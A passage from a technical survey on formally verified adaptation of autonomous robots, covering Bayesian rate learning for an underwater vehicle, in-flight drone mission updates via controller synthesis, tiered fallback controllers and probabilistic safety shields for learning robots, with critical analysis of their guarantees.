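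Each model is a continuous-time Markov chain that describes one fixed plan, so unlike an MDP it has no actions to choose from. An event with rate $\lambda$ occurs within time $t$ with probability $1-e^{-\lambda t}$ if no other event competes with it. When several events compete, the probability that a given one comes first is proportional to its rate. Zhao and colleagues assume that the rates for inspecting, travelling and preparing another attempt are known from earlier missions. The vehicle learns the rates of success, failure and damage as it works.

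Failed attempts are common enough to count. After $n$ failures in time $t$, the estimated rate is

$$\lambda=\frac{t_0\lambda_0+n}{t_0+t},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is an initial guess and $t_0$ is the amount of observation time the guess is worth. Experts may disagree about both, so the method accepts a range for each and computes the lowest and highest estimates that result. Suppose $\lambda_0$ lies between 0.016 and 0.018 and $t_0$ between 10 and 20 time units, which is close to the values in the paper. One failure in 50 time units then gives an interval from 0.0189 to 0.0197.

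For damage, $n$ is zero, and the estimate would depend heavily on the guess. The method therefore asks for less. An expert might be 90% sure that the damage rate is at most 0.001 per hour and have no opinion about the remaining 10%. Infinitely many probability distributions agree with this statement. Zhao and colleagues derive bounds on the estimates that all these distributions would give after $t$ hours without damage. The lower bound is zero. If the expert assigns probability $\theta$ to rates up to $\epsilon$, the upper bound is

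$$\lambda_u=\begin{cases}\epsilon+\dfrac{(1-\theta)\,e^{-1}}{t\,\theta\,e^{-\epsilon t}} & \text{if } t<1/\epsilon,\\[2ex] \epsilon/\theta & \text{if } t\ge 1/\epsilon.\end{cases}$$

| Hours without damage | Upper bound on the damage rate per hour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 0.0051 |
| 100 | 0.0015 |
| 1,000 or more | 0.0011 |

At first, the bound depends mostly on the 10% about which the expert has no opinion. Experience gradually rules out high rates, but the bound can never fall below 0.001, because the expert's statement allows a rate of exactly 0.001.

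The mission in the paper uses three ranges of damage rates instead of two. The experts assign a probability of about 0.88 to rates below one or two in a hundred million and about 0.10 to rates up to roughly ten times higher. The remaining one or two per cent covers all rates above that. The upper bound is deliberately very cautious. After 10 time units without damage, it can still be as high as 0.0008, which is tens of thousands of times the rate the experts consider most likely.

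The intervals for frequent events are less cautious. One failure in 50 time units is weak evidence, and an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from 0.0005 to 0.11. The method's interval, from 0.0189 to 0.0197, is much narrower because it accounts for disagreement among experts but not for chance variation in the observations. Zhao and colleagues describe the true rates as lying within their intervals, but their theorems bound only the average estimate across the permitted initial beliefs. A mission could therefore meet its requirement for every rate in the intervals and still be riskier than the requirement allows. Some of the learning robots in a later section use confidence intervals, which account for chance variation.

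### Three attempts at one chain

A plan's probability of catastrophic damage must not exceed 0.05, and its expected energy use must not exceed the energy left in the battery. Among the plans that meet both limits, the vehicle chooses one that cleans the most chains. For each plan, the model checker PRISM-PSY computes the lowest and highest values of damage probability and expected energy use over all rates in the intervals. The plan passes only if the highest values are within both limits.

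If the vehicle keeps trying to clean a chain until it succeeds or causes damage, the probability of damage is

$$\frac{r_{\text{damage}}}{r_{\text{damage}}+r_{\text{clean}}}.$$

The worst case combines the highest damage rate with the lowest cleaning rate. If these are 0.002 and 0.05, the risk is at most 0.038, and the plan passes. Several failed attempts suggest that this chain is hard to clean. If those failures reduce the lower bound on the cleaning rate to 0.03, the risk could be as high as 0.0625. The plan then fails, even though nothing has been damaged, because the vehicle is now expected to spend longer on a dangerous task.

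Zhao and colleagues simulate a vehicle travelling around six chains. Each plan specifies which of the remaining chains the vehicle will clean if they need it. When the vehicle reaches chain 3, eight plans include cleaning it, because each of the three later chains may be cleaned or skipped.

| Attempt at chain 3 | Plans that pass | Plan chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 to 8 | 1, which cleans all four chains | Fails |
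| Second | 2 to 8 | 3, at random from the three plans that clean three chains | Fails |
| Third | 4 to 8 | 5, the only remaining plan that cleans three chains | Succeeds |

Each failure used energy, so the battery no longer had enough for the most ambitious plans. The vehicle gave up one later chain to keep working on chain 3. By the time it started on the last chain, it had cleaned three, skipped one and found one that needed no cleaning.

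Model checking takes almost all the computing time. There are 64 plans to check at the first chain, and the number halves at each later chain, so the checks get faster as the mission goes on. The method would scale poorly to long missions because each added chain doubles the number of plans at the start. A mission with twenty chains would start with more than a million plans.

### When no plan passes

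The supplement to the preprint of *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023) describes a mission that goes less well. The vehicle fails to clean a chain three times, and the intervals for risk and energy use widen after each failure. After the third failure, no plan that includes this chain passes verification, so the vehicle skips it. Someone then has to launch another mission to clean the chain.

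The vehicle therefore gives up guaranteed completion to protect safety. It could skip all six chains without violating any of its requirements.

In the model, skipping a chain cannot cause damage, because only cleaning can. But the vehicle checks only plans that include cleaning the current chain. If they all fail, it skips the chain without verifying that it has enough energy to inspect the remaining chains and return to base. Even with that check, the energy requirement would offer weak protection, because it concerns expected use. A plan that needs 100 units on average passes with exactly 100 left, although the vehicle may well run out before it returns. The warehouse vehicle described earlier had a stricter rule, which never allowed it to run out of energy.

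Before each check, the method also subtracts the energy already used, but it resets the risk limit to 0.05. Suppose the vehicle starts with a plan that carries a risk of 0.05 and gets through the part that accounts for 0.025. It then learns something new and adopts another plan with a risk of 0.05. Measured from the start of the mission, the total risk is 0.025 + 0.975 × 0.05, or about 0.074. To keep the total within 0.05, the vehicle would have to deduct the risk it has already taken, as it does with energy.

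### Between a change and its detection

So far, the vehicle has been learning constant rates. If a rate changes suddenly, the vehicle's estimate will lag behind because it still includes all the old observations. *Interval Change-Point Detection for Runtime Probabilistic Model Checking* (Zhao, Calinescu and colleagues, 2020) adds a test for such changes. The interval for a probability normally narrows as observations accumulate, but it can widen again when the observed average leaves the range that the experts initially gave. This triggers a search for the most likely time of the change, and the estimator then restarts from the observations after that time.

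In their tests, the initial range was 0.2 to 0.4 and the true probability was 0.3 for the first 500 observations. A simple calculation predicts when the average should pass 0.4, and the results agree with it well:

| Probability after observation 500 | Average expected to pass 0.4 | Change detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | at 667 | at 690 |
| 0.5 | at 1,000 | at 976 |
| 0.4 | never | never |
| 0.7 for 100 observations, then 0.3 | never | never |

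Once the test detected a change, it accurately estimated when the change had occurred, placing it at observation 504 in the first case and 492 in the second. But the longer the vehicle has operated normally, the more observations it needs to detect a change. After 5,000 uneventful observations instead of 500, it would need about 1,667 more to detect even the change to 0.7.

Keeping only the latest 500 observations let the test detect the change to 0.4, though only at observation 924. With a narrower initial range, it detected the brief change but then missed the return to normal. Combining the 500-observation window with the narrower range caused four false alarms in a run where nothing had changed. The search took less than a second in each of these scenarios, so nearly all of the delay comes from waiting for evidence.

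The same paper includes a simulated underwater vehicle with a sensor that slows from 6 readings per second to 2 after 300 seconds. The vehicle detects the change at 358 seconds and estimates that it happened at about 299. For almost a minute before detection, the vehicle violates its requirement for accurate measurements while its model shows the requirement as met. Because it can estimate when the sensor slowed, it can identify where it took too few readings and go back to measure again. Going back can repair a gap in collected data, but it can't undo damage the vehicle has done to a chain.

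If a rate changes but stays within its interval, the last check still covers it even before the model is updated, as with the interval MDPs introduced earlier. The intervals narrow as the vehicle learns, which lets it approve more ambitious plans but gives it less protection against undetected changes.

Change-point detection cannot detect a change in the rate of catastrophic damage, because there are no events to count. If a stronger current makes damage ten times more likely, the vehicle will still observe no damage, and each further hour may even lower its estimate of the damage rate. To catch such a change in time, the designer would have to link the damage rate to something the vehicle can measure, such as the strength of the current. Fang, Calinescu and colleagues (2022) observe in *PRESTO* that self-adaptive systems typically respond only after violating a requirement, and propose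 predicting disruptions instead.

### How far the simulations go

The results for both the sensor vehicle and the chain-cleaning vehicle come from simulation. The simulators use MOOS-IvP, software that also runs on real marine vehicles, and Gerasimou and colleagues point out that controllers written for UNDERSEA can run on such vehicles directly. This makes a sea trial easier but does not replace one. Some of the same researchers earlier applied a simpler version of the estimators to data from a real deployment of underwater vehicles. That is evidence that the estimators can work with real data, but it does not show that a vehicle can safely use them to change its plan at sea.

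There is little evidence, even from simulation, that the robot stays within the risk limit. Zhao and colleagues show one mission in detail and time the checks over ten runs, but they do not report how often simulated missions end in damage. Because the experimenter sets the true rates in a simulator, a test could draw them at random, run thousands of missions and count how many exceed the limit of 0.05. Almost none would if damage rates were as low as the experts expect, so a useful test would also have to include rates near the upper bounds.

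A sea trial would test whether the model includes the right events. An engineer sets the model's structure before the mission, and the vehicle learns only the event rates. If the vehicle gets tangled in a fishing net and the model has no such event, no interval will account for it. One response is to use more detailed models, and *Verification and External Parameter Inference* (2025) deals with verifying several models that depend on one another. But each additional event needs a rate, and Zhao and colleagues list growing computation and the difficulty of obtaining even partial expert knowledge among the limits of their method.

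## A drone that receives a new mission in flight

The underwater vehicle in the last section changed its plan several times, but its requirements stayed the same. Operators may also want to replace the mission itself while the robot is working. *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel, 2021) gives the example of a drone that patrols at high altitude and sends low-resolution video to a control centre. Its operators learn that a person in a red jacket has gone missing nearby. They want the drone to fly lower and search sharper images for red objects, but it does not have the image-processing program for this on board. Calling it back to base for reprogramming would take time.

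In Zudaire and colleagues' system, a computer on the ground works out a new controller while the drone continues its old mission. The drone receives the controller by radio and switches to it in flight. The controller provably obeys the new mission's rules once that mission has started, and it also obeys any rules the operators have set for the changeover.

### A game without probabilities

The model is an automaton in which every transition is an event. The controller chooses the controllable events, such as "go to cell 5" (a square on the map) or "grab parcel 1". It can only observe the uncontrollable ones, such as "arrived at cell 5". The environment may produce any uncontrollable event that the model allows, as in the games against a free opponent, but no transition has a probability. A controller solves the problem if it never blocks an uncontrollable event, never gets stuck, and satisfies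 the mission formula on every possible run, so the guarantee is sure.

For a safety rule, the algorithm starts with the set of all states that do not break the rule. It removes every state from which an uncontrollable event could lead out of the set or from which no event stays inside it, and repeats this until nothing changes. Suppose cell 6 is forbidden and, in the model, a gust can push the drone from cell 5 into cell 6. The algorithm removes cell 5, and then every cell from which a gust could push the drone into cell 5. If the drone's current state is in the final set, the controller only has to avoid commands that lead out of it.

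Goals that the drone has to reach again and again, such as the two ends of a patrol, make the problem harder. Because synthesis for full LTL takes so much computation, Zudaire and colleagues use a fragment called GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity", whose formulas have the form

$$\bigwedge_{i} G F\,a_i\;\rightarrow\;\bigwedge_{j} G F\,g_j.$$

If every assumption $a_i$ about the environment holds again and again, then every goal $g_j$ must also hold again and again. Algorithms can solve such games in time polynomial in the number of states, but that number doubles with each parcel the drone may or may not be carrying.

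A typical assumption is that a drone heading for a cell will eventually arrive. If the drone gets caught in a tree, this assumption fails and the formula is still true, even though the drone cannot finish its patrol. The completion guarantee therefore applies only when these assumptions hold.

### Swapping, stopping, starting and reconfiguring

The update method comes from *Dynamic update of discrete event controllers* (2018). That version covered only safety rules, and Zudaire and colleagues extended it to missions with recurring goals. Four events make up the changeover:

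- **hotSwap**: the new controller takes over from the old one.
- **stopOld**: the old mission's rules cease to apply.
- **startNew**: the new mission's rules begin to apply.
- **reconfig**: the drone loads or removes software, and a new model of the environment replaces the old one.

The new controller determines when to trigger the last three, but not when the swap happens, because that depends on when the synthesis ends.

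Let $\varphi_{\text{safe}}$ be the safety rules of the old mission and $\varphi'$ the whole of the new one. The operators also write a transition requirement $\Theta$, a formula that limits what may happen during the changeover. The new controller must satisfy four conditions:

$$\varphi_{\text{safe}}\;W\;\text{stopOld},\qquad \Theta,\qquad G(\text{startNew}\rightarrow\varphi'),$$

$$G\big(\text{hotSwap}\rightarrow(F\,\text{stopOld}\wedge F\,\text{reconfig}\wedge F\,\text{startNew})\big).$$

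The operator W ("weak until") works like U, except that the second event doesn't have to happen. The first condition keeps the old safety rules in force until stopOld, and the third puts the new mission in force from startNew onwards. The last condition requires the changeover to finish eventually. Without it, a controller could follow the old mission forever and the update would still count as safe. The condition sets no deadline, so anyone who needs one has to add it as a safety rule.

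The simplest transition requirement is that stopOld must not come before startNew. The drone must then always obey the rules of at least one mission, and those of both between the two events. If no controller meets all the conditions, the operators find out before anything changes on board, and the drone continues its old mission.

### One controller for every point in the old mission

In the main example, a drone carries three types of parcel between places A, B and C. It takes type 1 from A to C, type 2 from C to A and type 3 from B to C. It must never fly empty, because it needs a minimum weight. The old controller therefore flies the drone in a loop from A to B to C. The new mission adds a place D and changes the destinations.

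The drone keeps flying during the synthesis, and nobody knows how far it will get before the new controller is ready. Suppose the controller is ready when the drone is between B and C with parcels of types 1 and 3. When the drone reaches C, it is no longer allowed to unload them there, because the new mission sends them elsewhere. It picks up a type 2 parcel and flies on with all three. If the synthesis takes a little longer, the old controller will have unloaded both parcels at C, and the drone will be flying to A with the type 2 parcel.

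The same new controller handles both cases. The synthesis tool computes it together with a function that maps every state of the old controller to a starting state of the new one, so the new controller starts with the right information about the drone's cargo and position.

Sometimes the controller has to delay the change. Suppose the new mission also forbids carrying all three types at once. A drone approaching C with types 1 and 3 would break this rule as soon as it picked up a type 2 parcel. The new controller therefore keeps following the old mission while the drone unloads both parcels at C and picks up type 2. It then switches missions, and the drone flies to B instead of A.

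The old mission's safety rules stay in force until stopOld, but its promises to deliver lapse as soon as the new controller takes over. In the first case above, the customers at C never get their two parcels. Zudaire and colleagues chose this default because some updates have to abandon pending deliveries. Operators can protect the old promises by adding

$$(\text{available}\rightarrow F\,\text{deliver})\;W\;\text{stopOld}$$

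to the transition requirement. The drone must then deliver every parcel that became available before stopOld, though it may do so afterwards. Another option would be a safety rule that allows stopOld only when the drone is carrying nothing. Because stopOld has to happen eventually, the drone would have to unload first.

A new mission may also need new equipment or a new map. In a second version of the example, place D lies outside the old map, and a new type of parcel needs its own gripper software. The new map leaves out some old cells and splits another in two. The drone may reconfigure only in a cell that has a counterpart on the new map. If it reconfigures in the split cell, the controller cannot determine which half the drone is in, so its plan must work from either half.

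### When the two missions contradict each other

Sometimes no update satisfies the simplest transition requirement. Zudaire and colleagues describe a drone patrolling six cells arranged in two columns. The old mission patrols the left column and forbids the right one, where people or other vehicles may be working. The new mission patrols the right column and forbids the left. Each cell is forbidden by one of the missions, so the drone can never satisfy both at once. A recent survey, *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), warns more generally that when a robot reacts to a change after it has occurred, there may be no reaction that still provably satisfies the specification.

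Dropping the transition requirement altogether would make an update possible, but the drone could then do anything between stopOld and startNew, including flying back and forth over the people at work. A more sensible requirement confines it to the bottom row:

$$G\big(\text{OldStopped}\rightarrow((\text{at}_4\vee\text{at}_5)\;W\;\text{NewStarted})\big).$$

The drone flies to cell 4 under the old rules, stops the old mission, crosses to cell 5 and starts the new one. This resolves the logical contradiction, but the people in the right column may still be there when the drone arrives. The proof does not guarantee their safety, because the operators have declared the crossing acceptable, so somebody has to clear cell 5 before the drone crosses.

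### Two real flights and two simulated ones

Zudaire and colleagues tested four mission changes. They tested two in flight on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a simple quadcopter, and the other two in a simulator for drones that use the ArduPilot autopilot software.

| Change of mission | Vehicle | Cells | Original controller | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol with new areas and no-fly zones | Real quadcopter | 163 | 0.5 s, 20.1 MB | 7.4 s, 46.7 MB |
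| Survey cut to half the area to save battery | Simulated aeroplane | 1,251 | 0.5 s, 14.0 MB | 1.8 s, 16.2 MB |
| Fire lookout, then a closer survey | Simulated quadcopter | 1,834 | 0.3 s, 15.8 MB | 36.8 s, 35.1 MB |
| High patrol, then a low search for red objects | Real quadcopter | 48 | 0.4 s, 16.5 MB | 15 s, 54.6 MB |

The updates took roughly 4 to 120 times as long to compute as the original controllers, because an update has to cover both missions and the ways of switching from one to the other. The slowest synthesis took 36.8 seconds, during which a drone flying at 10 metres per second would cross about twelve of that mission's 30-metre cells.

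The update for 48 cells took eight times as long as the one for 1,251. The number of cells does not affect the size of the synthesis problem, because the controller in both simulated missions does not represent each cell separately. It gets the next cell from an iterator, a program that works through the list of cells, and uses another program to check whether that cell lies in the chosen area. If it does, the controller sends the drone there.

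In the real patrol flight, the transition requirement was looser than in the six-cell example. It barred the drone from two local obstacles but did not confine it to a corridor. The drone stopped the old mission while it was inside the new no-fly zone and started the new mission only after leaving that zone. In between, neither mission's no-fly zone applied.

The battery scenario starts with an alarm that the aeroplane is using too much power to survey the whole area. The user halves the area so that the aeroplane can at least cover one connected part completely. The new controller is guaranteed to cover the smaller area, but its model doesn't include the battery, so the user has to judge whether the remaining charge is enough.

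The fire mission needed the most complex transition. A quadcopter was flying between two lookout points, turning slowly at each to film its surroundings, when the user ordered a closer survey of a third area. One transition rule forbade movement and sensing commands between the two missions. Another required the iterator to reset before the new mission started, because the drone might otherwise skip cells the iterator had already passed.

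The swap happened while the drone was on its way to a cell. The controller stopped the old mission at once, waited for the drone to arrive, reset the iterator, started the new mission and loaded the new software. Just before the last step, the drone turned once on the spot because no rule forbade it. The turn was harmless, but forgetting a rule could also permit something dangerous.

The real drone came down from its high patrol and used a newly loaded program to search for red objects. Between the two missions, it could carry out only commands that changed its height.

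Zudaire and colleagues checked informally that the drones behaved as intended. The flights are good evidence that operators can change a mission within seconds, but they do not show how often a changeover would go wrong.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The synthesis ran on a laptop on the ground, connected to the drone by Wi-Fi. Out of range, the drone can continue its current mission but cannot receive a new one. This limitation would rule out the method for most underwater vehicles. Memory is unlikely to prevent synthesis on board, since no update needed more than 55 MB, but the slower processor of an onboard computer might.

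In a model without probabilities, the designer must either include a rare gust that could blow the drone across the whole map, which can make the mission impossible, or leave it out, in which case the guarantee doesn't cover it. Unlikely moves in the operator game pose the same problem. In an MDP, the designer could give the gust a small probability and accept a small risk.

An event outside the model can also leave the controller without a response, for example if the drone arrives in a cell it was not heading for. The onboard software then switches to a preset fallback controller. The four update conditions do not cover this fallback, so the guarantees for both missions no longer hold after the switch.

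Operators also have to write the new formulas while the drone is in the air. *Automatic Syntax Error Repair for Discrete Controller Synthesis using Large Language Model* (2025) proposes using language models to repair syntax errors in such specifications. This could save time, but a formula with correct syntax can still omit an important rule.

### Falling back one tier at a time

A designer can prepare several models, from cautious to optimistic, instead of relying on one model and one fallback. *Robust Degradation and Enhancement of Robot Mission Behaviour in Unpredictable Environments* (D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues, 2015) does this for a robot that surveys five regions of a city. In each region, the robot may receive a reward or suffer damage. Its most important task is to keep collecting reward 1, which is available only in region 1.

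| Tier | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Each region always gives the same reward | Reward 1 and at least one other reward, again and again |
| 3 | Region 1 gives another reward at most five times in a row | Reward 1 within seven commands |
| 2 | The robot always arrives where it is heading, and region 1 keeps giving reward 1 eventually | Reward 1 and a visit to the base, again and again |
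| 1 | The robot may end up in a neighbouring region | No damage of the worse kind |

Tier 1 guarantees only safety. The robot never heads for region 3, because it might end up in region 4, where it could suffer the worse kind of damage. Tiers 2 to 4 add increasingly strong completion guarantees.

Each model allows less to happen than the one below it. The synthesis starts at the bottom, and each controller may do only what the controller below it would also do. A robot in tier 4 therefore also avoids region 3, even though the trip would be safe in its own model. If an assumption fails, the robot has done nothing that the lower controllers rule out, so it can continue from where it is.

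D'Ippolito and colleagues describe one run in which the robot loses all four tiers, one at a time. The robot gets reward 2 in region 1, which ends tier 4. The sixth such result in a row ends tier 3. The robot then heads for region 1 but arrives in region 3, which ends tier 2. Finally, it is damaged in a region that is harmless under the tier 1 model, and no guarantee remains. An event that violates the tier 1 model would end all four tiers at once.

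The tiers have no probabilities either, so a designer cannot tell how long each will last. If region 1 gives reward 1 half the time, the probability of six failures in a row is 1/64. Over 100 rounds of collecting the reward, the robot would drop out of tier 3 with probability 0.79. D'Ippolito and colleagues leave calculating such risks to future work.

The robot can also return to a higher tier. A person or a learning component first has to judge whether that tier's assumption holds again. The planner then estimates the current state of the tier's model from recent events and tries to synthesise a controller that works despite the remaining uncertainty. For example, if the last command was to go to region 1, the robot must be in a state in which it can arrive there.

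The complete stack of controllers had 2,427 states and took about three seconds to synthesise on a laptop. In a demonstration with a similar mission, a Nao humanoid robot recognised coloured balls as rewards. When the experimenters broke the top tier's assumption about damage, the robot dropped to a lower tier and immediately went for repairs.

Like the office robot that completes as much of its mission as it can, this robot keeps part of its guarantee when it cannot keep the whole. Its tiers let it respond immediately, but only with guarantees the designer has prepared in advance. The drone's operators can give it a mission nobody anticipated, but they have to specify it and wait for the synthesis. Tiers could also replace the drone's single fallback controller, although neither group tested this.

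### Teams, larger models and probabilities

*Assured Mission Adaptation of Multi-Robot Systems* (Romeiro de Moraes, 2025) applies transition rules to teams of robots. In its example, a hospital robot breaks down while carrying a sample to the laboratory and has to hand it to another robot. Normally, a robot may open its drawer only beside the nurse or in the laboratory, which would make a handover in the corridor impossible. The framework, called AMAR, first brings the robots involved to "quiescence", a state in which they are carrying out no task and meet all the preconditions for the change. A weaker rule then allows the drawer to open during the handover. Before the mission, engineers use a NASA tool called FRET to check that the requirements for each phase are compatible.

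In 50 simulated missions, AMAR adapted successfully in 46 and a simpler method in 25. When the first robot broke down before collecting the sample, both methods succeeded every time. When it already had the sample, AMAR succeeded in 21 of 25 cases and the simpler method in none, because the simpler method's robots opened the drawer in a forbidden place. AMAR's robots opened it there too, but a transition rule permitted this during a handover. The difference therefore comes more from the transition rule than from better behaviour by the robots.

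AMAR relies on monitors to detect violations during the mission, but they were less dependable than the checks made beforehand. In replayed mission logs, the monitors missed 227 of 1,000 violations. They missed some because they sampled the signals only twice a second, so a false arrival signal lasting a tenth of a second, for example, could fall between samples.

Larger teams and maps also make synthesis slower. *Scaling GR(1) Synthesis via a Compositional Framework for LTL Discrete Event Control* (Gagliardi, Braberman and Uchitel, 2025) presents a method that avoids building the whole model at once. The method computes a controller that keeps a few components in states from which they can still achieve their part of the goal. It then simplifies the result and combines it with further components.

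Only the last step makes the system reach its recurring goals. These goals come last because they may have no most permissive controller, which is one that allows every acceptable behaviour, whereas a safety rule always has one. With a recurring goal, a controller can always put off the goal one more time. The method solved problems up to 1,000 times larger than synthesis on the whole model could. Mission updates with recurring goals reduce to the same type of problem, so the method may speed them up too. Operators who only want to add goals may not need a new controller, since some shields can take on new goals while they run.

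*Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vazquez Flores, Imrie and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) extends probabilistic models to situations that engineers did not design the system for, and provides quantitative guarantees for the adapted models. A probabilistic version of the drone's update would also have to subtract the risk taken during the old mission from the new mission's limit, as the chain-cleaning vehicle should have done between plans.

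## Service robots behind a shield computed from a known model

The drone in the last section received a new controller only when its operators changed the mission. A robot that learns by trial and error changes its policy constantly, so engineers put it behind a shield. They compute the shield from a model of the dangers, such as how other vehicles in a warehouse tend to move.

The earliest shields blocked every action that could lead to a bad state, even if that outcome was unlikely. In a busy warehouse, this may leave the robot with no permitted action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020; first circulated in 2018) proposed a shield that tolerates some risk. One of its two case studies is a fork-lift robot that collects packages from shelves and takes them to the exit while other fork-lifts do the same. Some corridors are too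 narrow for two vehicles, and the area near the exit is crowded.

### Comparing each action with the safest one

To build the shield, engineers first observe small warehouses and count how often the other vehicles take each corridor when the robot is in roughly the same place. If a vehicle turned left in 30 out of 40 such observations, they give that turn a probability of 0.75. They then build an MDP from the positions of all vehicles. They leave out the packages, which would enlarge the model but don't affect collisions. In the other case study, the arcade game Pac-Man, leaving out the dots that the player collects cuts one model from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹².

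Finally, a model checker computes a risk for each action $a$ in each state $s$. This risk, $\text{val}_s(a)$, is the lowest probability of a collision that the robot can still achieve after taking the action. The shield allows the action if

$$\delta\cdot\text{val}_s(a)\;\le\;\min_{a'}\text{val}_s(a'),$$

where $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strict the shield is. At $\delta=1$ it allows only the safest actions, and at $\delta=0.5$ it allows up to twice the lowest risk. The following numbers show how this differs from a fixed limit:

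| Risks of three corridors | Allowed with $\delta=0.5$ | Allowed with a fixed limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.03, 0.08 | 0.02 and 0.03 | all three |
| 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.20 and 0.30 | none |
| 0, 0.001, 0.05 | only 0 | all three |

Jansen and colleagues chose the relative rule because it always leaves the robot at least one action, even in a dangerous spot. However, the rule sets no upper limit on the risk. It can also be too strict. If one action carries no risk, the shield blocks every action that carries any. At the staircase in the first section, the shield would never let the parcel robot set off, because standing still carries no risk.

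The risks cover only the next ten steps. Over an unlimited time, a collision is often certain, so all actions would look equally bad. Errors in the model also add up as the lookahead grows. To save computing time, Jansen and colleagues calculate the risk from each vehicle separately and then combine the results as if the collisions were independent. This can underestimate the danger. Suppose two vehicles approach the robot from opposite ends of a corridor. The robot could escape either one alone by driving the other way, so both separate risks are zero, and the combined risk is also zero even though the robot is trapped.

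In the warehouse, Jansen and colleagues shielded only the crossings nearest the exit and trained a simple learning robot for 300 episodes. Each episode ended when the robot had delivered all packages or collided.

| Crossings with a shield | Average score | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −186 | 16% |
| 2 | −27.6 | 31% |
| 8 | 420 | 71% |

Shielding more than eight crossings made little further difference. The shield clearly helped the robot finish its work, because a crash ends its deliveries. But more than a quarter of the episodes still failed, so the shield reduced collisions without bounding them. In Pac-Man, the shield raised the share of games won from 4% to 84% on a small map with one ghost, but only from 1% to 7% on a larger map with three. With four ghosts on the largest map, the player won no games with or without the shield. Jansen and colleagues explain that ten steps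 of lookahead are too few to keep three or four ghosts from surrounding the player.

### Loosening the shield when the robot stalls

A strict shield may keep the robot waiting at a busy crossing for a long time. Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering $\delta$ whenever the robot stops making progress and restoring it once the robot moves on. This needs no new computation, because the shield has already stored the risk of every action. But the robot often stalls because the way ahead is dangerous, so lowering $\delta$ loosens the shield where the robot most needs it. Loosening the shield also does not guarantee progress, since the robot may use the newly allowed actions to drive in circles.

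*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes TempestPy, a current tool that uses a fixed risk limit instead. It allows all actions with a risk up to the limit, or the least risky actions if none qualify. In one simulation, a learner crosses slippery tiles next to lava. With limits of 0.01 and 0.001, it fell into the lava only a few times during training. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In another simulation, an opponent patrols the grid, and the tool treats it as the second player in a game. With a limit of zero, the learner consistently avoided the opponent.

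Users have to supply a model of the environment, except for the grid worlds that come with the tool, whose models it generates automatically. The tool can only handle small models.

### Computing the risk just ahead of the robot

Jansen and colleagues needed about six hours to compute the shield for their largest Pac-Man map, because they analysed every situation in advance. A robot encounters only a few of the possible situations, so *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) postpones the analysis until the robot needs it. A service robot that enters a corridor has no decisions to make until it reaches the far end, and a computer uses this time to work out the risks of the choices there.

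The other vehicles keep moving in the meantime, so the calculation averages over where they may be when the robot arrives. Suppose a vehicle will come down the northern corridor with probability 0.5, and if it does, going north leads to a collision with probability 0.4. The risk of going north is then 0.2. If the robot sees which way the vehicle turns before the robot reaches the junction, the risk rises to 0.4 if the vehicle enters that corridor and falls to zero otherwise. The update is quick because the first calculation already produced both values.

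On a standard computer, each calculation took less than a second for lookaheads of up to 17 steps. For 20 steps it took at most about three seconds, and for nearly 30 steps it took more than ten seconds on average and sometimes minutes. That would still be fast enough for a factory robot whose trips each take minutes. The method also suits a changing building, because the next calculation can account for a corridor that closes during the mission. However, it requires a model of how the other vehicles behave.

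The evidence comes from a two-player version of the computer game Snake, not a robot. With a lookahead of 15 steps, the learner never lost a game through a collision during training. After training, it won about 96% of its games, compared with 54% for a learner without a shield. As in the warehouse, the method covers only the next few steps and gives no bound for a whole mission.

### A car that drives on old information

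Narasimhan, Bhat and Chinchali (2023), in *Safe Networked Robotics with Probabilistic Verification*, tested a shield on a physical one-tenth-scale racing car that follows another car as closely as it can without coming within 0.2 metres. The follower sends its laser scans over Wi-Fi to a remote computer, which sends back a speed command. On a congested network, the command may be based on an old scan, taken when the leader was farther away.

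Engineers compute this shield before the drive, and it then runs on the car itself. To deal with the delay $\tau$, they define the state as everything the car can know: the last observed distance, the commands carried out since then, and the current delay. If no command arrives during a step, the delay grows by one. Otherwise it stays the same, shrinks or drops to zero, with probabilities estimated from recordings of the network. An ordinary MDP with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions grows to roughly

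$$|S|\cdot(|A|+1)^{\tau_{\max}}\cdot(\tau_{\max}+1)$$

states, where $\tau_{\max}$ is the longest delay. With five possible speeds, a maximum delay of two steps makes the model about 108 times larger, and a maximum of three makes it 864 times larger. In simulations with three steps of delay, the main computation took close to an hour.

The shield allows a speed if the car can still stay safe with a probability of at least $\epsilon$ after choosing it. If no speed qualifies, the shield allows only the safest one. In the hardware test, with $\epsilon=0.95$, the car stayed a safe distance from the leader, whereas without a shield it came too close. The shielded car also adjusted its following distance to the network delay, averaging less than 1.25 metres while the delay was under 100 milliseconds and about 1.5 metres when the delay rose to 200. Another version of the shield, which used only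 the maximum delay and not the probabilities, also kept the car safe but farther from the leader.

These runs show that a shield can work with real sensors on a real network, but they don't show how often it would fail. The network may also change, and if the delay exceeds the assumed maximum, the car enters a state that the model doesn't contain.

Unlike the shields described so far, this one can have a proven bound on the probability of staying safe for the whole run. Before the drive, an algorithm raises $\epsilon$ step by step until the shielded car stays safe with the required probability. This requires knowing the controller. If a person steers the car or the controller is still learning, the algorithm instead computes the risk of the worst policy the shield allows.

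The drawback is that the shield applies the same $\epsilon$ regardless of the risk the robot has already taken. The robot from the first section can take a risk of 0.1 at each of four steps, with a limit of 0.1 on the total. If the shield allows the risky action at one step, it allows it at all four, for a total risk of 0.34. The algorithm therefore has to raise $\epsilon$ until the shield never allows the action, even though taking it once would be acceptable.

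### Exceeding the limit by changing plans

A robot that replans has the same problem even without a shield. In *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty*, Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2017) study robots that have only rough estimates of where obstacles are, and show two ways a limit can mean something other than what the robot's owner expects.

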